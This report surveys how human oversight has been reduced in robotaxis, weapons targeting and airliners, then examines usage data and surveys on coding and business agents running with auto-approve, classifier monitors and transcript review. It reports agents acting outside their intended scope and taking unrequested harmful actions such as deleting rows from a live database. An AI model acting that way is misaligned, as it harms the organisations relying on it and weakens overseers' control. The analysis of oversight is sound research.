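After the crash, the industry and its regulators moved towards the view that a person who mostly watches is a poor safeguard and the car has to be safe without one, rather than concluding that safety drivers need closer supervision. California first permitted driverless testing and deployment on 2 April 2018, two weeks after the crash, according to a California State Assembly (2026) hearing paper. Companies also had a commercial reason to remove the safety driver. A robotaxi with a safety driver costs as much in wages as an ordinary taxi, and its owner also has to pay for the sensors.

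Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, replaced the person in the car with remote staff. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. This ratio overstates the load because not every car is on the road at once. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, and keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes 11,760 working hours a week, so the cars cover about 340 miles for each hour an agent works. If the cars average 20 miles an hour, which is a guess, about 17 of them are moving for each agent on duty. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that the fleet had grown to roughly 4,000 by October 2026 and that Waymo wanted 20,000 by the end of 2027.

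Waymo's staff answer requests from its cars rather than watch them continuously, which nobody could do properly for 17 moving cars. When a car's software encounters something ambiguous, such as an obstacle in its lane, it sends a request to a pool of workers. One of them looks at the scene and offers information or suggests a path, usually within seconds, and then returns to the pool. The car keeps driving itself in the meantime and can reject the advice. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before a worker has answered. The company also rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, because a dispatcher follows a flight for its whole duration.

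Someone watching a car could notice a mistake that its software has missed, but a remote assistant who answers the car's requests sees only the situations that the software has recognised as difficult. If the software wrongly classifies the road ahead as clear, it does not request help, so remote assistance would probably not have saved the woman in Tempe. A coding agent that stops only when it is stuck gives its user the same limited view.

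Other companies give remote staff different amounts of control. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), Aurora's remote staff can only advise its driverless trucks, and if nobody answers, the truck is designed to make a safe manoeuvre such as leaving the freeway. May Mobility's staff can approve driving choices outside the car's normal permitted behaviour, which puts them in the loop for those choices. According to Tesla's reply to Markey, its staff can drive a stuck car directly as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour.

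Outsiders cannot easily judge how much these workers matter. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies the office asked refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. The office also found no federal standards for the work. In one case the NTSB investigated, a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus that had its stop sign out, after a remote worker gave the car wrong information. The companies had all assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

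Even so, replacing taxi drivers with autonomous systems under limited live human oversight may well have made the roads safer. Waymo reports that, over their first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers had in the same areas. This is the company's own comparison, but it covers a lot of driving.

Regulators contributed to that result. Rules that California adopted in April 2026 require manufacturers to test with a safety driver before they test without one, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. The state can also restrict a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather its cars drive in, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

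### Weapons that leave a person seconds

Navies and armies stopped requiring a person to approve each shot in missile defence because attacks happen too fast. A missile flying at about the speed of sound covers 10 kilometres in roughly 30 seconds, and a ship's crew may not detect it until it is that close. The US Navy's Phalanx gun can therefore find, track and fire at an incoming missile by itself. The crew decides when to switch the gun to automatic and can stop it, but has only seconds to notice if it has targeted the wrong object.

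When people keep the decision, they can still have too little time to make it. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The directive defines a weapon as "semi-autonomous", or "human in the loop", if it engages only targets that a human operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that this includes some guided missiles that need no further control after launch. The directive requires all weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires training and an interface that trained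 operators can readily understand. It does not apply to non-weapon systems, which appears to exclude software that only recommends targets.

The Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, is software of that kind. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one screen, suggests and ranks targets, and proposes which unit should strike them and with what. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the US military used it in the war that began on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, one every 86 seconds on average. This average gives an idea of how much checking the pace required, but it doesn't measure the time spent on each target, because many people worked on them at once and planners had chosen many of the sites long before.

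On that first day a US missile strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to more than 170, most of them children. The site had once been part of a military compound, and the targeting database still listed it as one.

People disagree about how far AI contributed. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes former officials and people familiar with the campaign, who blamed the analysts who maintained the target lists. They said the compound would have been on a list that the military had compiled over decades and its lawyers had scrutinised, and that staff would have reviewed it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. They were describing normal practice and did not establish what anyone checked in this case. Klare reports a preliminary military assessment that staff added the school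 to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but also that officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

Later accounts of the Pentagon's internal inquiry treated AI as a more important factor. Officials told Bloomberg that some personnel had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. They also blamed cuts in civilian-protection staff and an order for an overwhelming first assault, which shortened the time for finalising targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The New Indian Express reports in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* that an analyst had noticed changes at the site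 as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

None of these accounts describes a machine deciding alone to attack a school. The US commander said people kept the final authority over what to strike, and the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person made the final decision at Minab, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The dispute is over how good the human review was. If Bloomberg's sources are right, staff relied on software to detect stale data, but the software's maker considered that the customer's job. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

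While the inquiry continued, a presidential memorandum of 5 June ordered an update of Directive 3000.09. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego worried that a rapid revision could shorten testing or curtail human judgement (Gallego, 2026). A Senate committee meanwhile endorsed a draft law that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Monitoring after deployment looks weak in any case. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Congress's watchdog surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems in use.

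### Why airliners still have pilots

Autopilots have flown airliners through most of the cruise for decades, yet US airline flights must still have at least two pilots. Airlines were willing to cut crews, since they dropped the flight engineer once cockpit instruments could do that job. Their reasons for stopping at two fit the incentive argument fairly well.

Wages matter less in a large aircraft because they are spread over many passengers. In an invented example, two pilots who together cost $500 an hour and fly 150 passengers add about $3.30 per passenger per hour, while a taxi driver who costs $25 an hour and carries one passenger adds $25. Removing the pilots would not make the flight much faster either. But a crash can kill everyone aboard, and the airline cannot hide it.

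Aircraft also cannot easily stop. Aurora's truck can pull off the road when its remote staff don't answer, but an aircraft with a failed engine or a sick passenger has to keep flying until someone chooses an airport and lands there, perhaps in bad weather. The pilots are there largely to handle situations that the autopilot cannot. A dispatcher on the ground also follows the flight, so airlines pay for people to monitor it continuously from two places.

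### From routers and taxis to office agents

Coding agents and other office agents are more like taxis than airliners, because wages make up most of the cost of supervising them. An agent can also usually pause without hurting anyone, which makes it easier to leave unsupervised, provided it recognises when to pause.

Organisations are also likely to remove or sideline the human operators of AI systems before regulators have settled what should do the operators' job, as happened in all three industries. Knight's router was sending orders automatically before 2003, at least seven years before the SEC adopted the market access rule. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers while remote assistance has no federal standards. The military used Maven at full speed under a directive that was probably not written for it. Some rules can come first, as in California, which licensed driverless cars before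 companies could deploy them.

The safeguards that worked depended on narrow tasks. A share order has a price and a size, so software can check it against a dollar limit before it leaves the firm. No similar number separates a harmless email to a supplier from a damaging one. California can restrict a robotaxi fleet to certain streets, speeds and weather, while an office agent may rewrite software and edit customer records on the same day. A robotaxi company also needs a permit and a period of testing with a driver before it can remove the driver. For most office work, a developer needs no permit or testing period to switch on auto-approve.

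## What usage records show

Companies that sell coding agents can measure how often customers switch on auto-approve and how long the agents then run. Anthropic published an unusually full record of this in its February 2026 study of agent autonomy. The data came from interactive Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic can follow from start to finish, and from a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending an email. Anthropic cannot reliably link the API calls into sessions, so it judged each one separately.

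Privacy constraints kept Anthropic's staff from reading the data, so Claude read each call in context and estimated, for example, whether a person was involved. These figures therefore come from a vendor studying its own product and relying on that product's estimates. Turn lengths and settings are more reliable because software can record them directly.

### How long agents run

A turn in Claude Code begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and for months it stayed between 40 and 55 seconds. Someone who waits 45 seconds for an answer has hardly left the agent unsupervised, so most use of Claude Code is consistent with the old objection that organisations would not leave AI systems to run on their own.

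The longest turns changed much more. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that newcomers may have lowered the figure, because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and that people may have returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

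Rare long turns can still account for much of an agent's running time. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 turns, 999 last 45 seconds each and one lasts 12 hours. The long turn makes up about half of the total running time, but the median is still 45 seconds.

Two later sources measured the same product. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses data from companies that buy Jellyfish's software for tracking engineering teams, so it is also vendor data. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) uses independent data from almost 18,000 sessions, most of them with Claude Code, that open-source developers agreed to publish.

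| Source | Claude Code users | Period | Median turn | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All interactive users | Around October 2025 | About 45 seconds | Under 25 minutes |
| Anthropic | All interactive users | Early January 2026 | About 45 seconds | Over 45 minutes |
| Jellyfish Research | Client companies | Spring 2026 | 1 minute | 94 minutes |
| Baumann and colleagues | Open-source developers | February to September 2026 | About 20 seconds | 55 minutes |

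The 94 minutes may not reflect a real doubling since January, because Jellyfish Research counts differently. Its formula adds a minute to every turn and includes time when the agent was idle. In a small sample of the longest runs, one agent had spent more than three hours waiting for another system to finish testing and releasing code, and another had done little except check something every ten minutes. The longest turns exceeded 150 minutes when users first tried Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, but then settled near 90, within the previous model's range.

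Baumann and colleagues write that agents are working autonomously for longer, but their 55-minute figure covers the whole period, so it cannot show a trend by itself. The figure is also less reliable than it looks, because at most about 230 of their 229,000 turns can lie beyond the 99.9th percentile, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool. These sources don't show whether the longest interactive turns kept growing after January.

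The number of agents running at once has grown more clearly. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's own data to study its coding agent, Codex. They added up each person's agent time over a day, so ten agents running for an hour each count as ten agent-hours. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had 2.5 agent-hours. Employees at the 99th percentile had about 71, up 88% since early April. Somebody with 71 agent-hours who worked a 12-hour day and ran no agents overnight would have an average of about six to follow at a time. If the agents also ran overnight, much of their work would happen while the person slept.

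OpenAI's staff are unusual users because they have no usage limits. Outside the company, agent time at the 99th percentile started much lower and rose by about 25% among users on business plans and 50% among individuals. About two-thirds of outside users never ran two agents at once in the week studied. Cursor, which sells a competing coding tool, reports a similar divide among its users. Of its most engaged users, 86.6% had started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of those between the median and the 90th percentile.

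Single runs can last far longer than any of these percentiles. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes a test in which an agent worked on a design tool for about 25 hours without interruption. The test shows that such runs are possible, but a vendor's demonstration doesn't show how common they are.

### The evidence for a deployment overhang

Anthropic's case for a deployment overhang rests partly on the steady growth in the length of the longest turns. The company argues that if ability had been the only limit, turn lengths should have jumped with each new model. The steady growth could instead reflect users' increasing trust, more ambitious tasks or improvements to the product. A changing mix of users could also produce it. But the jump that Jellyfish Research saw with Opus 4.7 suggests that ability matters too, at least for a few weeks after a release.

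Usage data from Anthropic's own employees is better evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Evidently, people could give the agent more freedom than they did in August without getting worse results. But the data doesn't show how much more freedom they could have given it in December, and better models may have caused both changes.

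The February study also compares the longest turns, about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 completes half of all tasks that take people nearly five hours. This comparison adds almost nothing to the case. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, since METR's is human working time and the other is clock time. An agent working at seven times human speed would finish a five-hour job in about 43 minutes, so both figures could describe the same work. METR's tests also have no users who interrupt or answer questions, and mistakes in them have no real consequences.

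A fairer comparison with METR's horizon would use the size of the tasks that people delegate, measured in human hours. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by May 2026, 25.6% of a sample of individual Codex users had made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours. This share had grown almost tenfold since the start of the year. A model estimated the hours by reading transcripts, and OpenAI calls the estimates directional. But if they are roughly right, a sizeable minority of users already delegate jobs close to the limit of what METR could measure in early 2026. In that case, those users have little room left to assign larger tasks to current models, though they may still be supervising them more closely than necessary.

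### More auto-approval and more interruptions

New users of Claude Code, with fewer than 50 sessions, ran about 20% of their sessions on full auto-approve. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users still supervise the agent, but instead of approving every action, they let it work and step in when something goes wrong.

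An interruption shows that someone was there, but interruptions are fairly rare. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 interactive sessions, found that a typical session has about four turns. If experienced users have an independent 9% chance of interrupting each turn, they would interrupt about 31% of four-turn sessions at least once, compared with 19% at the newcomers' rate. In the other 69%, some users were no doubt watching and saw nothing wrong, while others may have been away.

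Users interrupt agents for different reasons. In February, Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions and attributed 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections, 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% to users already having enough help. Anthropic also accepts that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input regardless of how closely they monitor the agent.

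In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, open-source developers were still paying attention to Claude Code's work. They interrupted it in about 4.5% of turns, and this rate was stable over time. Much more often, they let it finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported that something was broken. They did this after about 46% of prompts, and about as often when the agent had written nearly all the code.

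Users also look closely at plans. Claude Code can propose a plan before it changes anything. The step that ends planning makes up 0.1% of the agent's tool calls but was the last call before 14.7% of interruptions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of requests for permission to act. The 3% figure may reflect approval fatigue, or requests that were mostly harmless. Either way, a user who stops approving individual actions may be giving up less oversight than the number of prompts suggests.

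This fits Anthropic's reading quite well for short turns, where a user checks the plan, waits a minute and reads the result. But checking before and after the agent acts cannot stop a damaging command in the middle of a long run, and there is little evidence that anyone watches long runs. Jellyfish Research classed 83% of the longest turns as having low human involvement, compared with 9% of ordinary ones. The difference is partly an artefact, because a turn ends when the user types something, so the long turns are bound to be those in which nobody typed.

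A user's absence matters less if the agent stops to ask when it is unsure, but the sources disagree about how often Claude Code does this. Anthropic found in February that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. They may have counted only questions asked through a dedicated tool, which would explain some of the gap. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

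### When auto-approve became the default

By June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. About 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Almost half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let it run some of these commands without asking, and many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

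On 14 August Anthropic changed the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and small-team plans, so that users no longer approve each action unless they choose to. Instead, software called a classifier checks each action and blocks those it classes as dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions again. In August large organisations could still opt in or out, but Anthropic said it planned to change their default too. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

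After August, a high rate of auto-approval no longer shows that users trust the agent, since many of them never changed a setting. For these customers, automated monitoring has also replaced the human in the loop as the normal arrangement. Anthropic's own agents work in a similar way on a much larger scale. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 of them were running at any one time in August on the company's main internal platform, and a monitor checked every action before it took effect. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people saw roughly the 50 most urgent, or one in 2,000.

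Anthropic offers some evidence that the change made its customers safer. It examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference is large, but users had chosen their own mode and may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm. The figures also compare automated monitoring with human approval, and leave out sessions in which users had bypassed both, which are the closest to what the old objection was about.

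Baumann and colleagues measured another kind of harm, security flaws, by scanning code with a detection program before and after each change. Where the agent had written more than 99% of the code, it introduced 0.47 flaws per thousand lines, compared with 0.15 where people and agents shared the writing and 0.12 where people wrote everything. Developers may leave different sorts of code to agents, so weaker supervision may not explain the extra flaws. Users who left nearly all the code to the agent objected to its work about as often as other users did, but the flaws still ended up in the code.

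### Agents that other companies build

Claude Code is a single product, used overwhelmingly for programming. The API sample covers thousands of customers, though software engineering still accounts for nearly half of the calls. Anthropic estimated that 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% had a human in the loop in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

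The 73% of calls with a person "in the loop" is an upper limit, and the term doesn't require a person to approve each action. When Anthropic's staff checked Claude's labels, those reporting no human involvement were nearly always right, but Claude sometimes labelled calls as having involvement when they had none. So at least a quarter of the calls probably had no human involvement visible to Claude. The percentages are shares of actions, so an agent that edits files all day counts far more than one that sends a single payment. If irreversible actions were as likely as others to have no visible human involvement, about 2,200 calls in the sample would fit both descriptions. The true number could be much lower if companies supervise irreversible actions more closely.

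Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic gives two likely reasons. Approving each step becomes less practical as the steps multiply, and complex tasks may come from experienced users, who grant the AI more freedom. As a result, the least supervised work is also where errors are probably hardest to spot.

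Anthropic also had Claude score groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Most of the highly autonomous groups were mundane. Routine checks on whether computer systems were working scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, and meeting reminders scored 7.6 and 1.7. Retrieving patients' medical records was riskier, at 4.4, but scored only 3.2 for autonomy. Few groups scored high on both, and Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest were security tests. On this evidence, companies in early 2026 mostly gave agents freedom where mistakes would do little harm, as the incentive argument predicts. But the method drops any group of actions that came from too few customers, so a handful of reckless deployments would not appear.

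### What the logs leave out

The records best cover work where a person is most likely to be present. Anthropic measured turn lengths in interactive sessions, and it acknowledges in its June study that the non-interactive use it left out is a substantial share of activity. Johnston and colleagues also excluded runs started by a script. Nobody is at the keyboard when such runs begin, so the true share of unattended work must be higher than in the interactive figures, by an unknown amount.

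Logs can also make supervision look weaker than it is, because people may review an agent's work after the session ends. Programmers usually submit changes as "pull requests", which colleagues can inspect before merging the code. In August 2026 Jellyfish reported, from data on more than 1,300 companies, that agents accounted for 48% of pull requests at the heaviest adopters. Yet AI was the only reviewer for just 0.7% of merged requests at the median company, and for 3.5% or more at the companies that relied most on AI-only review. These figures may miss requests that received no review at all, and they exclude any request with even one human comment. Even so, most of these companies seem to have kept reviewing code after it is written, despite no longer approving each step.

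Each vendor also sees only its own traffic. A company that lets Claude write code under close supervision may run another firm's model unattended in its sales department, and neither vendor would see both uses. Companies can also run models with downloadable weights on their own machines, leaving no vendor with a record of the use.

No log records whether anyone was looking at the screen. A developer who reads every line for 45 minutes without typing leaves the same record as one who has gone home. Researchers can at least ask builders about this in surveys. The time an agent spends waiting for an answer would be a useful clue, since someone who is watching replies quickly. But Johnston and colleagues remove gaps of more than 30 minutes from their totals, because these mostly reflect agents that are paused or waiting for the user. This is a sensible way to measure how much work agents do,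 but it discards one of the few signs that a user was away.

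## What organisations report in surveys and product documents

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams that build agents and collected 306 survey responses between April and November 2025. Their main survey results come from the 86 responses about systems in production or on trial with real users.

Most of these builders kept their agents on short runs. Of the 60 who said how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said ten or fewer, including 47% who said fewer than five. A coding agent could use ten steps just finding and opening the files it needs.

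People also do most of the evaluation. Of the 31 builders who answered the question about evaluation, 74% have experts, operators or users check whether outputs are correct, and 52% use another AI model as a judge, usually alongside people. A person doesn't necessarily see every result. Some of the checking happens during development, and some teams have a model score its confidence in each response, then send the doubtful ones to experts and check a sample of the rest.

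Pan and colleagues conclude that organisations deliberately accept less capable agents in order to keep control of them. In 16 of the 20 interviewed teams, engineers had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent used in insurance always looks up a patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It does each task by itself but cannot pursue a different goal. Another agent investigates faults in live systems and writes reports for engineers, but has no permission to change anything. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and that agent ran in a sealed test environment.

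This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that businesses will limit agents that make costly errors. But the builders limited their agents mainly because the agents were unreliable, and that reason could weaken as agents improve. Pan and colleagues think human involvement may last anyway, as a deliberate design principle. Short runs can also be unattended. Fifteen of the 20 systems can work in the background while staff do other things, and some process requests in overnight batches. An agent running overnight could take eight steps with nobody watching, even if a person must approve the ninth.

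The paper presents its results as evidence of how builders approach the problem "rather than as fixed prevalence estimates". The researchers recruited partly through their own professional networks, and many companies do not let staff discuss such systems. The numbers are also small, and even a random sample of 31 would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way.

### What the products allow

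The AI Agent Index by Staufer and colleagues describes 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. The researchers relied on public documents and did not test how the agents behaved. They asked the developers for corrections, but only four of 30 gave substantive comments. The index includes only products that work with some autonomy, so it cannot show how common autonomy is among AI products in general.

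Chat assistants mostly ranked at levels 1 to 3 on Feng and colleagues' five-level autonomy scale, because they carry out one set of actions and then wait for the user. Browser agents, which click and type on websites, ranked at levels 4 and 5. Some ask before they log in or pay. But with two of the five browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, users cannot easily step in while a task is running.

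People are more involved when a business agent is being designed than when it runs. An employee typically sets up the agent on a visual canvas, choosing what starts it, which tools it has and what it may not do. Once the agent is live, an event such as an incoming email or a database change can start it with nobody present. Staufer and colleagues found that six of the 13 business platforms often operate this way. HubSpot's Breeze, for instance, requires approval of actions by default when a customer builds an agent, but automatically triggered agents can run in the background without approval.

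The oversight that remains is mostly the anticipatory kind that Baum and Laux describe. It gives less protection here than it might seem to, because nobody at the company decides to start a given run, so nobody has a reason to check on it.

Staff also need a way to stop the agent, and 20 of the 30 products document one. Four that run autonomously do not: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM's watsonx and the automation platform n8n. These four may still have a stop control that Staufer and colleagues could not find in public documents, and a customer could presumably cut off the agent's access to other systems. Some business platforms only let a customer stop all its agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment, which a manager may hesitate to do over a suspected minor error by one agent.

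### How many organisations skip approval

Product documents do not show how many customers use these options. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports the closest recent figures, from a survey that the technology news site VentureBeat ran in August among 140 of its readers and panel members. Among respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents, 32% already let some low-risk changes go into live systems with only automated checks, 24% were building towards this, and 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future.

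The first two groups together make up 56%, down from 75% in July, which Plumb presents as a loss of trust. Most of the fall was among respondents still building towards allowing such changes. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) gives figures for what appears to be the July survey. Among all respondents, including those without agents, the share building towards allowing the changes fell from 33% in July to 20% in August. The share already allowing them fell from 34% to 27%, a difference that could easily be chance in samples this small. Different people answered each survey, and all of them had chosen to take part.

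The two accounts also describe the question differently. Plumb writes about changes that agents make, while the July account seems to be about releasing new versions of the agents. A company could release a new version without human review and still have a person approve everything the agent does.

Surveys from late 2025 suggest that only a minority of organisations used fully autonomous agents. Consulting Magazine (2025) reports that in a survey of nearly 900 business leaders by the consulting firm Protiviti, nearly 20% were using fully autonomous agents or planned to within a year, while most preferred semi-autonomous ones. In a Harvard Business Review survey covered by Fortune (2025), 43% of respondents trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised uses or less important processes.

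Oversight policies vary with the stakes. KPMG, another consulting firm, surveyed 130 business leaders at about the same time. Of these, 60% did not let agents access sensitive data without human oversight, and just under half reported having a human in the loop even for high-risk work.

*AI Adoption Research*, commissioned by the UK government's technology department (DSIT), has the best sample but the oldest data on agents. Interviewers telephoned 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025, and researchers weighted the answers to match UK firms by size and sector. Of the businesses that used AI, 84% reported at least some human input or checking of its outputs, 67% reported a significant amount, and 2% reported none. But most of these businesses used AI to write text, and only 7% used agents. A person can easily check a marketing email before sending it, so these answers are weak evidence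 of how businesses oversee agents that send emails themselves.

### When agents broke the rules

Cawley's September 2026 article, *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*, reported a more alarming result. The headline can hardly describe UK firms in general, because in June only about 35% of those with ten or more employees told the UK's statistics office, the ONS, that they used any AI.

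In July, Harris Poll surveyed 685 chief information officers (CIOs) in eight countries online for Dataiku. *AI-Agent sprawl*, an article in the Polish magazine Wprost, reports that 53% of the UK respondents said an agent had broken company rules and harmed the business or its customers, compared with 31% across all eight countries. The article adds that Dataiku sells tools for managing AI, so the findings suit its business.

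"Gone rogue" is also a strong term for what the CIOs were asked about. According to Gulf News' *Rapid rogue AI containment remains a challenge*, the question covered agents that violated "business intent, policy or expectations" while working within their technical limits. An agent with full permission to set prices would count if it gave a customer an unusually large discount. Across all countries, another 48% of CIOs said they had caught such an agent before it had any effect.

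The number of UK respondents may be small. According to MSP Channel's *UK CIOs grapple with AI Agent control*, an earlier Dataiku survey of 600 CIOs included 75 from the UK. With a random sample of that size, the 53% would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The UK figure would still be above the average for all countries, but that may be because British CIOs are more willing to report problems.

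Two security companies have sponsored surveys on similar questions. The research firm EMA ran one for Cequence Security, which Mascellino (2026) covers in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*. Salt Labs, part of Salt Security, ran the other, which ITPro covers in *AI agents have a mind of their own*.

| Survey and sponsor | Who answered | What counted as an incident | Share reporting one | Ability to stop an agent |
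|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris Poll for Dataiku | 685 CIOs | An agent violated business intent, policy or expectations | 79%, including 31% with actual impact | 10% could reliably contain it within one to two hours |
| EMA for Cequence Security | 202 technology and security leaders | An agent acted outside its intended scope | 65%, including 29% with measurable impact | 32% could contain it automatically within minutes |
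| Salt Labs for Salt Security | More than 380 security and technology professionals | A confirmed or suspected action that nobody intended, expected or authorised | 50% | 17.5% could stop it automatically |
| VentureBeat, August | 140 readers and panel members | An agent or other AI feature passed internal tests, then failed a customer | 61% of those that test before release | Not reported |

In each of the first two surveys, about three in ten organisations reported incidents with real effects. The sponsors of the first three surveys all sell products that would help with the problem, but that does not make the answers false. A greater limitation is that none of these results separates supervised agents from unsupervised ones. An agent can break a policy even while a tired employee approves every step. The surveys therefore show that agents often do things their organisations did not want,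 but not how many of those incidents a person watching would have prevented.

The surveys are more useful on what oversight remains. In the EMA survey, 54.5% of respondents needed hours of manual work to detect and contain an agent acting out of scope, and just over 46% could not easily produce a full record of what one agent had done over the past 30 days. In the Dataiku survey, 68% of UK CIOs said it would take more than a day to find and stop an agent that broke the rules. An agent that finishes its work in an hour would be done before then, so at these companies human oversight of a short run mostly means reviewing it afterwards. Even that review is doubtful, because only 49% of the UK CIOs said their firm had been able to reconstruct what an agent that had broken the rules did.

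Respondents often express more confidence than their other answers support. Decideo's *Etude Dataiku* reports that 90% of the CIOs were confident they could see and track every agent in their organisation, but 81% had no control over agents that staff built outside approved systems. Wprost reports the 81% as lacking full control, which is a weaker claim. In the EMA survey, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% limited agents to the minimum access required. A manager's assurance that people supervise the company's agents therefore deserves some scepticism, even when it is sincere.

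### Why the answers differ

In a survey for the software company SAP, also reported in July, 79% of more than 750 IT decision-makers at large UK companies said AI assistants had raised productivity without reducing human control (Salivio, 2026, *UK firms embed AI in workflows but keep human control*). This seems to contradict the Dataiku survey, but both results could be true. The SAP question combined productivity and control in one statement, and it was about assistants, which may only give advice. A company can also keep formal control of an agent that breaks its rules.

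Many respondents are unsure what an agent is. The software company ChapsVision reports in *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* that only 13% of the business leaders it surveyed said they could easily tell a real agent from an assistant or a simple chatbot. Few of the businesses DSIT interviewed in depth had heard the term "agentic AI".

The term "autonomous" is no clearer. Deloitte (2026) reports that 61% of the leaders it surveyed expect most of their agents to be "generally autonomous" within four years, but its wording includes people who oversee the agents, which could describe a human on the loop. The research firm Gartner (2026) uses "autonomous business" for a strategy in which software agents make decisions and act. IT Voice reports that 27% of the 469 senior executives in Gartner's survey expect their organisations to operate primarily without human intervention by the end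 of 2028. This sounds much closer to unsupervised operation, but it is a forecast by people who may never have set up an agent, and 54% said their automation was still limited to specific tasks.

Survey answers also depend on the respondent's job. The ONS notes that surveys of senior executives put AI use at 71% of UK firms, about twice its own figure. It explains that executives tend to report whether the firm uses AI anywhere, while lower estimates capture direct use by workers or particular parts of the business. The ONS also found that 55% of employed people used AI for work or education, so some staff probably use tools their employers do not know about. The engineers who responded to Pan and colleagues knew their own system well but could not report on AI use in other departments, such as sales. A CIO reports on the whole company but may have read the logs of very few agents.

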